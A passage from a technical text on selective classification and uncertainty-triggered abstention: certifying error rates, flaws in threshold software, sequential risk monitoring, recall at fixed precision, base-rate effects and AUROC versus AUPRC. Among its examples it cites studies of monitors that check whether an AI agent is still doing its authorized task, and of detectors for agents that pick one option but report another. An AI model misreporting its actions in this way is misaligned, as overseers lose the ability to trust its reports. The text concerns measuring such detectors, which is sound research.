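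Abstention can reach any target in that example because extreme measurements leave almost no doubt about the class. In other problems, even the easiest inputs carry some risk of error. If that risk is 0.5%, for example, no threshold can meet a target of 0.4%. Faulty labels can also make a target unreachable. If 1% of the calibration labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier appears to have a 1% error rate at every threshold. The remedy in that case is to check the labels.

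If a designer keeps adding 200 labeled examples and retesting until a threshold passes, a bad threshold has many chances to pass by luck, and the guarantee no longer holds at the original δ. One remedy is to assign each attempt a share of δ in advance.

### What the algorithm and the software return

When certification fails, the procedure should report that it found no threshold. Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the 2017 algorithm, instead returns the last threshold it tried and its error bound, even if that bound is above the target.

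Suppose the algorithm runs on 5,000 calibration examples with δ = 0.001, and no threshold meets the target. Each step fails, so the next tries a stricter threshold. The first step accepts 2,500 examples, the second 1,250, the third 625, and the thirteenth only one. If the model's prediction on that example is correct, the algorithm returns the example's confidence score as the threshold, with an upper bound of 99.99% on the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention in a footnote that the bound can be far from the target when the confidence score is badly skewed.

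A small calibration set produces the same output even with a flawless classifier. With 500 examples and the same δ, the search has 9 steps, and certifying a 1% error rate would take 906 accepted examples even with no errors. The search therefore ends at a threshold that accepts a single example, even if all 500 predictions are correct. A threshold that accepted all 500 would have had a far more informative bound of 1.8%, but the search starts in the middle and never tries it.

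The last step can also fail after an earlier one has passed, and the returned bound may then be slightly above the target. Because dividing δ is meant to cover all the steps, an implementation can instead store the loosest threshold that passed and return it. If none passed, it should return an explicit failure and the system should abstain on every input, as happens with some language models.

Standard software for recall at fixed precision can instead return a recall of 0 and a threshold of 1,000,000. Lightning AI's *Recall At Fixed Precision*, a documentation page for the TorchMetrics library, includes an example with four inputs, five classes and a required precision of 50%. The classifier confuses two of the classes, and for each of them the highest precision at any threshold is 25%. The function returns 0 and 1,000,000 for both, and also for a class that never occurs in the data, so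 the output doesn't distinguish a poor model from missing examples.

No probability reaches 1,000,000, so a rule that selects cases at or above that threshold selects nothing. This is safe when selecting a case means accepting a prediction, but when it means firing an alarm, the alarm never fires. A program that passes the threshold to a safety trigger without first checking for a recall of 0 would switch the trigger off without raising an error.

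The torcheval library has a similar function. PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.classification.recall_at_fixed_precision* describes the result as the highest possible recall at the minimum precision, but does not describe what happens when no threshold reaches that precision. Its worked example does not test this, because 5 of the 7 cases are positive and the required precision is 50%, so selecting every case meets the requirement. Anyone who relies on the function should test it on data where no threshold can meet the requirement.

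Both functions compare the requirement with the precision observed in the sample. If the single highest-scoring case is positive, precision at that threshold is 100%, so even a 99.9% requirement counts as met. In the acceptance view, certifying 99% precision at δ = 0.05 takes at least 299 accepted examples. A valid threshold from these libraries is therefore much weaker evidence than a certificate, even when the recall is above 0.

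### Monitoring labelled outcomes

After deployment, new labels can show whether the selective error is still below the target. Engineers want to check often, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If they test a fresh batch every week, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. Rechecking a growing sample also makes false alarms more likely. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard lower bound with a 10% error rate and recomputed it as the sample grew to 1,000. The false-alarm rate soon rose above 10%.

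They use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however long the monitoring lasts. Their method computes an upper bound U on the model's error on labelled data from before deployment. After each new label, it updates a lower bound Lₜ on the error since deployment, and raises an alarm when

**Lₜ > U + tolerance**

The two bounds split δ, usually equally. If the error never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ. The method works with any bounded loss and makes no assumption about how the data change. A fixed limit can also replace U plus the tolerance. For a selective classifier, that limit would be the target, and the monitor would count only accepted predictions.

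*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within the limit α. The wealth starts at 1. After each prediction, the test multiplies it by 1 + λ(z − α), where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past data only. The alarm fires when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the claim is true, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

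With a limit of 1% and λ = 2, every error multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and every correct prediction multiplies it by 0.98. At a true error rate of exactly 1%, the wealth stays the same on average. For δ = 0.05, the alarm fires when the wealth reaches 20. Six errors in the first 200 accepted predictions bring it to about 14, and seven bring it to about 42. If the true error rate is 3%, the wealth takes roughly 230 predictions to reach 20 at its typical rate of growth.

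The bet can also be reversed to certify the target when the data come from one unchanging population. Multiplying the wealth by 1 + λ(α − z) makes it grow with each correct prediction, and reaching 1/δ certifies the target. A designer can then keep adding labels and rechecking without dividing δ among the checks. With the largest possible bet, the wealth reaches 20 after 299 correct predictions, which matches the minimum for a 1% target, but a single error reduces the wealth to zero. With λ = 0.5, it takes 601 correct predictions, plus about 137 more for each error.

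A long period of good performance can delay a breach alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average error since deployment when the data may drift. Suppose the first 10,000 accepted predictions have an error rate of 0.5%, which then jumps to 3%. The average reaches 1% only after another 2,500 predictions, 75 of them wrong. The betting test has a similar problem if λ stays fixed, because the wealth shrinks while the error rate is low. After 1,000 predictions at 0.5%, the wealth would typically be below one millionth.

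One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm eventually becomes likely, so the guarantee instead covers the average time to a false alarm. That average is at least 1/δ steps, according to a 1971 result by Lorden that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite. At δ = 0.05 the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, and guaranteeing at least 10,000 requires a δ of 0.0001.

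The experiments support the claim that these monitors separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it altered ones in batches of 50, with an alarm set for a 10-percentage-point rise in error. Over 50 runs per condition, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, a system that outputs sets of possible labels received photographs with three levels of fog. Only the densest fog consistently reduced its performance by more than the 5-point tolerance. These tolerances are much larger than a 1% error target, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take far more labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that, for a related method, the expected delay grows as the increase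 in error gets smaller.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to need fewer labels. At each step, it receives one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the monitor uses the labelled inputs to correct for mistakes in those guesses, so the guarantee holds even if the guesses are poor. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the true error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about step 800. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm during the test.

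The gain was similar with a small language model that answered benchmark questions. The questions became harder from step 200, the true error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. When a better labelling model, GPT-4.1, supplied the guesses, the alarm came earlier, at about step 450. These delays are long, even though the image test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter δ would lengthen them.

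The Python library MAPIE implements the label-only version. Its tutorial, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, monitors a classifier whose upper bound on error is 8% on reference data, and sets the alarm limit at 13%. In three simulated streams, the monitor raises no alarm when nothing changes, detects an abrupt change soon, and takes longer to detect a slow drift. A designer with a 1% target would have to set the limit to 1% instead, which the software allows.

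An alarm is a reason to stop accepting predictions while someone finds the cause. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* suggests that the model may have to go offline for retraining. In milder cases, a stricter threshold may be enough. Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for each candidate threshold and keep the thresholds whose bets have not raised an alarm. If none remain, the model itself needs an update. Any thresholds that remain are still not certified. The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a designer who keeps switching among them.

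All the tests whose guarantees don't depend on assumptions about the model need labels for accepted predictions. A selective classifier doesn't normally produce these labels, because people review only the inputs that trigger and accepted predictions go straight into use. The operator therefore has to audit a random sample of accepted predictions. If the audit covers 5% of them, collecting the 230 labels in the betting example takes 4,600 accepted predictions, about 138 of which are wrong at a 3% error rate.

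### The trigger rate as a signal without labels

Labels can also arrive late, a problem *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies in risk decision systems. The trigger rate is available immediately because the rule already computes an uncertainty score for every input.

Suppose the rule triggered on 20% of inputs during calibration, so the operator expects 200 triggers in the next 1,000 inputs but sees 260. If the inputs are independent and nothing has changed, the number of triggers has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12.6. The excess of 60 is 4.7 standard deviations, and a count at least that high has a probability of about 3 in a million, so something about the inputs has almost certainly changed.

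The calculation treats the expected rate as known. If the 20% is estimated from only 1,000 calibration examples, it is also uncertain, and the same excess is about 3.2 standard deviations. Dependence among inputs weakens the evidence further. A thousand consecutive frames from one camera may contain a single patch of fog, which could cause all 60 extra triggers. An operator who checks the count every day also needs a sequential test, and the betting method provides one if it is applied to triggers instead of errors.

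The trigger rate can rise without a rise in selective error, because the inputs may have become harder while the rule still catches the difficult ones. A lower rate can be just as worrying, because the model may be confident about unfamiliar inputs. In either case, it is sensible to label a random sample of recent accepted predictions and check their error rate.

A steady trigger rate is only weak evidence that the error rate hasn't risen. The uncertainty score depends only on the input, so the trigger rate stays the same if the right answers change but the inputs don't. This could happen at a bank whose applicants look the same as last year but default more often because of a recession. The trigger rate can also stay the same when new kinds of input receive low uncertainty scores. In the earlier example, the rule accepted 800 of 1,000 predictions, and 16 of those were wrong. If 40 inputs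 of a new kind replace 40 accepted inputs that were classified correctly, and the model is confidently wrong on all of them, the selective error rises from 2% to 7% while the trigger rate stays at 20%.

Even when errors affect the trigger rate, the effect can be too small to detect. At 80% coverage, a rise in selective error from 1% to 2% means 8 more accepted errors per 1,000 inputs. If the same change also caused 8 extra triggers, the trigger count would rise by less than its standard deviation of 12.6.

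## What does recall at fixed precision measure?

Recall at fixed precision measures the share of positive cases that a rule can select at a required precision. It complements a guarantee on selective error, which limits the error rate among accepted cases but sets no minimum for how many cases the rule accepts.

Let s(x) be a score that is high for likely positives, and let the rule select an input when s(x) ≥ t. With P(t) and R(t) for the precision and recall at threshold t, and q for the required precision:

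**R@P(q) = the largest R(t) among thresholds with P(t) ≥ q**

*Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, and for training it takes the maximum over models as well as thresholds. Loosening the threshold can only add cases to the selection, so recall never falls. The measure is therefore the recall at the loosest threshold that meets the precision requirement.

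### A calculation with seven cases

PyTorch's documentation for *torcheval.metrics.BinaryRecallAtFixedPrecision* includes an example small enough to work by hand. Five of its seven cases are positive, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.35. The two negatives have scores of 0.4 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Selected | Positives among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.2 |
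| 0.60 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 1.0 |

With a required precision of 50%, every threshold qualifies and the highest recall is 1.0. Two thresholds reach that recall, and the function returns the stricter one, 0.35. With a required precision of 90%, only the first two rows qualify, so the recall is 0.8 at a threshold of 0.60.

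Three positives share the score 0.6, so no threshold can select just one or two of them, and recall jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. Precision can be higher at a lower threshold, as Park noted. Here it rises from 80% at 0.40 to 83% at 0.35. If the required precision is 82%, a threshold of 0.40 fails but 0.35 passes, so a search that stopped at the first failure would report a recall of 0.8 instead of 1.0.

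### Accepting predictions and raising alarms

The measure answers different questions in the acceptance view and the alarm view. In the earlier example, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and the rule triggers on 200. Suppose its designer can also choose among three other thresholds:

| Triggers | Errors caught | Acceptance precision | Acceptance recall | Alarm precision | Alarm recall |
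|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 93.7% | 99% | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 64 | 96.0% | 96% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 84 | 98.0% | 87% | 42% | 84% |
| 400 | 96 | 99.3% | 66% | 24% | 96% |

In the acceptance view, the recall at 98% precision is 87%. This means that 87% of the classifier's correct predictions can go straight into use while at most 2% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Coverage and recall both rise as the threshold loosens, so the threshold with the highest recall also has the highest coverage. Coverage equals recall × accuracy / precision, here 0.871 × 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.80. Maximizing recall at fixed precision is therefore the same problem as maximizing coverage under a target error rate, but without the guarantee.

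In the alarm view, recall at 80% precision is 40%, because the rule catches 40 of the 100 errors when at most one trigger in five may be needless. In the acceptance view, recall at 80% precision is 100%, because accepting every prediction gives 90% precision. Since the same classifier and score can give either result, comparing recall at 80% precision between two papers that use different views is meaningless.

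Requiring more precision also moves the threshold in opposite directions in the two views. In the acceptance view, the system accepts fewer predictions, which makes it more cautious. In the alarm view, it raises fewer alarms, which lets more errors through. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) reports results for a system that raises alerts when AI agents' performance degrades. At the most sensitive threshold, 58% of alerts were justified, and they caught 47.5% of the degradation events. At the strictest, 74% were justified, but they caught only 8.5% of the events. Among the four thresholds tested, requiring 60% precision would give a recall of 32%, and requiring 70% would leave more than nine in ten events without an alert.

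### Training a model for the measure

The usual way to get high recall at fixed precision is to train a classifier for accuracy and then choose a threshold, but this can work badly. Eban and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reverse measure, precision at fixed recall. In their drawing, the most accurate straight-line boundary classifies 90% of the points correctly, but shifting it to catch 95% of the positives lowers its precision to 50%. A line with a different slope has a precision of about 65% at the same recall.

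Recall at fixed precision is difficult to train for directly because it depends on counts. The number of true positives, for example, changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Eban and colleagues replace the counts with bounds, based on the hinge loss, that gradient descent can optimize. Let m = s(x) − t be the amount by which an example's score exceeds the threshold. Each positive example adds min(1, m) to a lower bound on the number of true positives, and each negative example adds max(0, 1 + m) to an upper bound on the number of false positives.

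A positive that clears the threshold by 0.4 counts as only 0.4 of a true positive. A negative that falls 0.5 below the threshold counts as half a false positive, although the rule doesn't select it. The bounds never overcount true positives or undercount false positives, so a model that meets the precision requirement under the bounds also meets it under the real counts. This guarantee applies only to the training data, not to new inputs.

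A precision of at least q means that (1 − q) × true positives ≥ q × false positives. At 95%, every false positive needs 19 true positives to offset it. Let L₊ be the total hinge loss on the positives, L₋ the total on the negatives, and N₊ the number of positives. The bound on true positives is then N₊ − L₊ and the bound on false positives is L₋. Maximizing recall becomes a matter of minimizing L₊ subject to

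**L₊ + (q / (1 − q)) L₋ ≤ N₊**

A standard technique, the Lagrangian, turns the constraint into a price μ ≥ 0 on violating it:

**minimize over the model and t, maximize over μ: (1 + μ) L₊ + μ (q / (1 − q)) L₋ − μ N₊**

Training alternates between a small step that adjusts the model and the threshold to lower this expression and a small step that adjusts μ to raise the expression. While the model violates the precision requirement, μ grows and the penalty on false positives increases. Once the model exceeds the requirement, μ shrinks and recall gets more weight.

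For a fixed μ, the last term is constant and the rest is ordinary training with weighted examples. Each positive has weight 1 + μ and each negative has weight μq / (1 − q). With q = 0.95, the weights are 2 and 19 when μ = 1, and 1.1 and 1.9 when μ = 0.1. Eban and colleagues point out that this supports the common practice of reweighting examples by hand until precision is high enough. The required precision alone doesn't determine the weights, because the right μ depends on the data. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Scott, Bellala and Willett, 2009) describes the same obstacle for a related criterion. An equivalent weighting of the errors exists, but calculating it requires knowing the distribution of the data, so a designer would have to train with many weightings and compare the results.

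The hinge bounds have no upper limit, so a few badly misjudged examples can dominate training. A negative example that clears the threshold by 3 counts as four false positives, and offsetting it at 95% precision takes the equivalent of 76 true positives. The proof that the alternating steps converge assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

Eban and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with one network design, where the positives are the images of a given class. At 95% precision, it raised recall by 36.6 percentage points over ordinary softmax training, but by only 1.9 points over a loss that trains the network to score positives above negatives, pair by pair. At 70% precision, the differences were 12.7 points over softmax and −0.2 over the pairwise loss. Most of the benefit came from training the network to rank, and aiming at one precision level added little. With no spread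 across training runs to compare it with, the 1.9-point gain could also be chance.

*Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter, 2021) avoids the multiplier μ by treating the threshold as a function of the model's parameters, chosen so that the constraint holds exactly. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which this threshold moves as the parameters change, and each training step accounts for that movement. Because the calculation is approximate, the method regularly resets the threshold to its exact value. Kumar and colleagues report that the method works particularly well for extreme constraints. Their worked examples fix recall, the false positive rate or the number of selected cases, each of which moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Precision can rise or fall, so several thresholds may satisfy a precision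 constraint.

Neither method applies directly to a classifier that abstains, because the positives are the classifier's own correct (or wrong) predictions, and training the classifier changes which examples count as positive. A designer can avoid this by freezing the classifier and training a separate score for it.

### A boundary in score and uncertainty

A threshold on a single score classifies all inputs with the same score the same way. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance* (Arora, Merugu and colleagues, 2024) also uses an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the score, so inputs with the same score can be classified differently.

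The reason is that scores based on little data tend to be further from the truth. Suppose 25% of all inputs are positive, but in one region of the input space 90% of the training examples are positive. Some of that excess is probably luck, so the best estimate of the region's true rate lies between the two figures. The formula that Arora and colleagues derive gives 84% if the evidence from the region has ten times the weight of the overall rate, and 57.5% if the two have equal weight. A model that ignores how much evidence there is would give a score of about 90% in both cases. Leaving some negatives out of the training set, a common practice when positives are rare, inflates the scores further.

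Their method chooses the boundary on labelled data held out from training:

1. Divide the examples into three equal groups by uncertainty, and each group into 500 equal bins by score.
2. For every possible total number of bins, find the selection with the most positives, taking the highest-scoring bins within each group.
3. Among these selections, choose the one with the highest recall that meets the precision requirement.

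Equal bins make this practical because, among selections of the same size, the one with the most positives has both the highest precision and the highest recall. Dynamic programming can therefore build the best selection one group at a time. Arora and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the bins differ in size, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

They tested the method on two sets of data about clicks on online advertisements, Criteo and Avazu, and on a private e-commerce set, E-Com. The main model was a Posterior Network, which outputs a whole distribution over probabilities. A second model took its uncertainty from dropout. The table gives recall at the required precision, averaged over five training runs for the main model:

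| Data | Required precision | Main model, score alone | Main model, both numbers | Dropout model, score alone | Dropout model, both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 90% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Avazu | 70% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| E-Com | 70% | 17.6% | 22.3% | 22.8% | 23.7% |

The 25% to 40% gain reported in the abstract is relative to very low recalls. In absolute terms, the main model gained 0.5 to 4.7 percentage points. On E-Com, recall from the score alone varied by ±9.7 points across runs, but the comparison within each run was more consistent, and paired tests gave p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. The advantage nearly disappears at lower precision. On Criteo at 60% precision, recall was 46.6% with the score alone and 46.9% with both numbers.

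The dropout results weaken the case for using the second number. On Criteo, the dropout model's score alone had a recall of 4.2%, compared with 2.7% for the main model using both numbers, so choosing a better model mattered more there than refining the boundary. An older method of refining the boundary, which assumes positives become more common as uncertainty rises, did worse than the score alone on all three data sets. Using too many bins also produced boundaries that fitted the held-out data but not the test data. A guarantee would require certifying the finished boundary on further examples.

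### How few examples decide the result

Recall at fixed precision can depend on a few cases near the threshold. *Synapse-Control* (2026), which describes a runtime controller for AI agents, compares seven acceptance thresholds on 266 candidates from AppWorld, a benchmark of agent tasks. As the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the number of accepted candidates falls from 181 to 172, but the number of wrong ones stays at two, so precision falls slightly, from 98.90% to 98.84%. At 0.95, all 164 accepted candidates are correct, so precision is 100%.

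A precision requirement of 98.8% would select a threshold of 0.80 here, and a requirement of 99% would select 0.95. The stricter requirement loses 15 correct candidates, about 8% of those the looser one accepts, because of the scores two wrong candidates happened to get.

Statisticians call one minus precision the false discovery rate. Scott and colleagues point out that its estimate, unlike that of an ordinary error rate, is a ratio of two random counts, because the number of selected cases also varies from sample to sample. Their bound on the gap between observed and true precision depends on how many cases the rule selects.

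In the example with 1,000 predictions, the same labels give a much less certain estimate of alarm precision than of acceptance precision. A rule that triggers on 50 inputs, 40 of them errors, has an observed alarm precision of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. A rule that accepts 800 predictions, 16 of them wrong, has an observed acceptance precision of 98%, with an interval of roughly 97% to 99%. Scott and colleagues' learning procedure excludes classifiers that select too few cases, because the error estimates for those classifiers may be poor. A designer can likewise require a minimum number of selected cases before considering a threshold.

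Software that computes the measure usually tries every threshold on the data it receives. If those are the test data, a threshold can meet the precision requirement by luck, overstating the model's recall. A threshold that selects 50 cases with a true precision of 90% will appear to meet a 95% requirement 11% of the time, and trying many thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck.

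In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) study monitors that check whether an AI agent is still doing the task its user authorized. In an appendix, they use the evaluation data's labels to choose thresholds for a fixed recall, and say that these thresholds are for diagnosis, not deployment. For the main results, they set the monitor's sensitivity parameter to 0.5 in advance, and later tried other values with one of their models. On computer-use tasks, where the harder failures are plausible steps that don't advance the task, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 74.5% at 0.5 and 93.9% at 0.3. Reporting the score at the best value would have added 19 points. Part of that gain is probably real, since 0.3 also did better on such failures in the two other benchmarks, but measuring how much would require fresh data.

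Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids this problem, as it does in certification. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), which detects internal ocean waves in satellite radar images, selects a threshold of 0.935 on development data and applies it to a sealed test set. Precision on the test set will rarely equal the required value and may fall below it, so a paper that uses this procedure should report the observed precision along with the recall.

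A detector can make no mistakes on separate data and still have a true precision below 100%. *Phantom Merge* (2026) tests detectors for cases in which an AI agent picks one option but reports another. One detector, with a threshold chosen without test labels, flagged 120 claims, all correctly. The paper describes this 100% precision as the observed value on a finite test set. At δ = 0.05, 120 correct flags out of 120 certify only that the precision is at least 97.5%.

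### The effect of the base rate

That 97.5% also assumes that positives are as common in use as they were in the test. Precision depends on the base rate, while recall doesn't. Let R be the recall, F the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the rule selects) and π the base rate. As a share of all inputs, the rule selects πR that are positive and (1 − π)F that are negative, so:

**precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)**

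A detector that catches 95% of positives and flags only 1% of negatives may sound good enough for any use. For 100,000 inputs, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

The detector is the same in every row. When positives are rarer, there are fewer cases to catch, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to check between 11 and 12 alarms for each real case.

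Solving the formula for F gives the false positive rate that a precision requirement implies:

**F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − q) / q**

If the base rate is 0.1% and recall is 95%, 90% precision requires a false positive rate F of at most 0.011%, or one false alarm in about 9,500 negatives. Certifying a rate that low at δ = 0.05 would take about 28,000 negatives with no false alarms.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of positives than real use does, because otherwise there would be too few to measure recall. Precision measured on such a set is therefore higher than it would be in real use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) corrects for this when evaluating a detector of failed runs by AI agents. The detector catches 63.2% of the failures when it flags 10% of the successful runs. Its precision is then 25% if 5% of runs fail, and 6% if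 1% fail.

The same correction affects the perfect score in *Phantom Merge*. The detector produced no false positives among 118 correct claims, but at δ = 0.05 this shows only that its false positive rate is below 2.5%. If the true rate were 2.5% and one claim in 100 were a real case, precision would be at most 29%, even with perfect recall.

An evaluator can therefore measure R and F on a test set with many positives and insert the base rate from actual use into the formula. The satellite study evaluates precision at the operational base rate for this reason. An error in the estimated base rate can change the result substantially. For the detector in the table, precision is 32% at a base rate of 0.5% and 66% at 2%. The calculation also assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set resemble those in actual use.

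In the acceptance view, the base rate is the classifier's accuracy, and F is the share of wrong predictions that the rule accepts. The rule that triggers on 200 inputs accepts 87% of the correct predictions and 16% of the wrong ones. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% while these two rates stayed the same, acceptance precision would drop from 98% to 95.6%, so selective error would more than double, from 2% to 4.4%.

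### Fixing the false positive rate instead

Recall at a fixed false positive rate replaces the precision requirement with a limit on F, such as 1%, and is easier to estimate. F never falls as the threshold loosens, so once it exceeds the limit, no looser threshold can qualify. The estimate of F also uses every negative in the sample, however tight the threshold is. Setting the threshold requires no positive examples, which helps when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* sets its thresholds using only successful runs.

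This measure also lets a reader convert between the two views, because the recall in each view is one minus the false positive rate in the other. For example, the rule that triggers on 200 inputs has a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 16% in the acceptance view, and a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 13% in the alarm view. Converting a precision also requires knowing the classifier's accuracy, which this conversion does not.

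The drawback is that a low false positive rate can still mean a heavy workload. Scott and colleagues give the example of a 5% rate applied to 1,000 negatives. This produces 50 false detections, which may be too many if each one needs an expensive investigation. If 1% of runs fail, the agent-failure detector with a 10% false positive rate would flag about 10.5% of all runs, and 94% of those flags would be false.

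Recall at a fixed false positive rate is better for comparing detectors across data sets, or when the base rate is unknown or likely to change. Recall at fixed precision is better for a system with a known base rate and limited review capacity, because the precision shows how much of the reviewers' time goes to real cases. If the base rate is uncertain, the operator can set the threshold by the number of alerts the team can handle, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends.

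Under both measures, recall can fall as far as the constraint requires, which is a problem when missed cases do the most harm. The alternative is to set a minimum recall and report the resulting precision. The satellite study sets a minimum of 80%, which is tolerable because the system finds many of the missed waves when it processes the images again. A trigger that stops a machine may have no second chance to catch a missed case, so its minimum recall has to be much higher, and its designers have to accept the needless stops that result.

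## What do the area measures show, and where do they mislead?

Recall at fixed precision describes a rule at one precision requirement. Researchers who compare uncertainty scores often don't know which requirement a future user will have, so they report the area under a curve that covers every threshold. In the alarm view, the usual choice is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, writes it as

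**AUPRC = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR**

where P(R) is the precision at the threshold that gives recall R. AUPRC is therefore the average precision over all levels of recall. Measuring the same area sideways gives recall at fixed precision, added up over every requirement from 0 to 100%. The two agree exactly if precision never rises as the threshold loosens, and otherwise the sideways area is a little larger.

### A ranking of ten predictions

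Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, three of them wrong, and a score ranks all ten from most to least suspicious. The errors are at ranks 1, 3 and 7.

| Triggers | Errors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 100% |

The average of the three precisions is 0.70, which is the AUPRC. Averaging recall over all precision requirements from 0% to 100% gives the same area. Recall is 100% for requirements up to 43%, 67% from there up to 67%, and 33% for higher requirements. These ranges contribute 0.43, 0.16 and 0.11 to the average, which add up to 0.70.

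More than half of that area comes from precision requirements below 43%, which may not matter to a user with few reviewers. The part below 30% doesn't depend on the score, because triggering on every prediction already gives 30% precision. That is why a random score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. In small samples its average AUPRC is higher, because an error ranked first by luck counts as 100% precision. With ten predictions and three errors, random rankings have an average AUPRC of 0.45, compared with a base rate of 0.30.

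In the acceptance view, the same ranking has an AUPRC of 0.90, compared with a base rate of 70%. A third measure, AUROC, is the same in both views. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, and the error ranks as more suspicious in 16 of them, so AUROC is 0.76. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

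### Which mistakes count most

Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this advice. They found 424 papers that give it, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, more than half cite only papers that don't make the claim.

Their argument starts from a formula for each measure. Set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and let F be the false positive rate there. With π for the base rate, and averaging over the positives:

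**AUROC = 1 − average of F**

**AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / trigger rate)**

In the ten-prediction example, F is 0, 1/7 and 4/7 at the three errors, and the trigger rate is 10%, 30% and 70%. F averages 0.24, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The ratio of F to the trigger rate averages 0.43. Multiplying this by 0.7, the share of predictions that are correct, gives 0.30, so the AUPRC is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

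The base rate is the same for every score tested on the same cases, so the difference that matters is that AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the trigger rate. A false positive rate of 1% lowers AUPRC ten times as much at a trigger rate of 2% as at 20%. AUPRC therefore emphasizes the top of the ranking, however rare the positives are.

McDermott and colleagues make this precise by considering the smallest possible improvement, which swaps a negative with the positive ranked immediately below it. They prove that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount. In the example, moving the error at rank 3 up to rank 2 adds 1/21 to AUROC, and so does moving the error at rank 7 up to rank 6. However, the first swap raises AUPRC by 0.11 and the second by only 0.02.

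Their theorem that the higher swap always raises AUPRC more is slightly too strong. The gain is proportional to the precision at the positive's old rank, divided by that rank minus one, so a lower swap can gain more if precision rises steeply further down. For example, in a ranking of four correct predictions, four errors, one correct prediction and one error, the lower swap gains 0.011 and the upper one 0.010. This happens only when a score's top alarms are mostly false, so the theorem is a good guide for any detector someone would want to use.

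### Groups with different base rates

AUPRC's emphasis on high scores can favour a group where positives are common over one where they are rare, because most high scores belong to the first group. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as the base rate in the second group approaches zero, the single swap that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves two cases from the first group. The proof assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated in the second group.

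Two experiments tested the effect on artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. The first repeatedly made whichever swap in the ranking raised the chosen measure most. The second, which was more realistic, shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the version that scored best on the chosen measure, and repeated this 25 times. When AUPRC guided the choice, the group with more positives improved much faster, and in the second experiment the other group's AUROC fell. When AUROC guided it, both groups improved together. But the second experiment had only 100 cases per group, so the group with the 1% base rate contained about one positive, and the results rest on 20 repetitions of the whole experiment.

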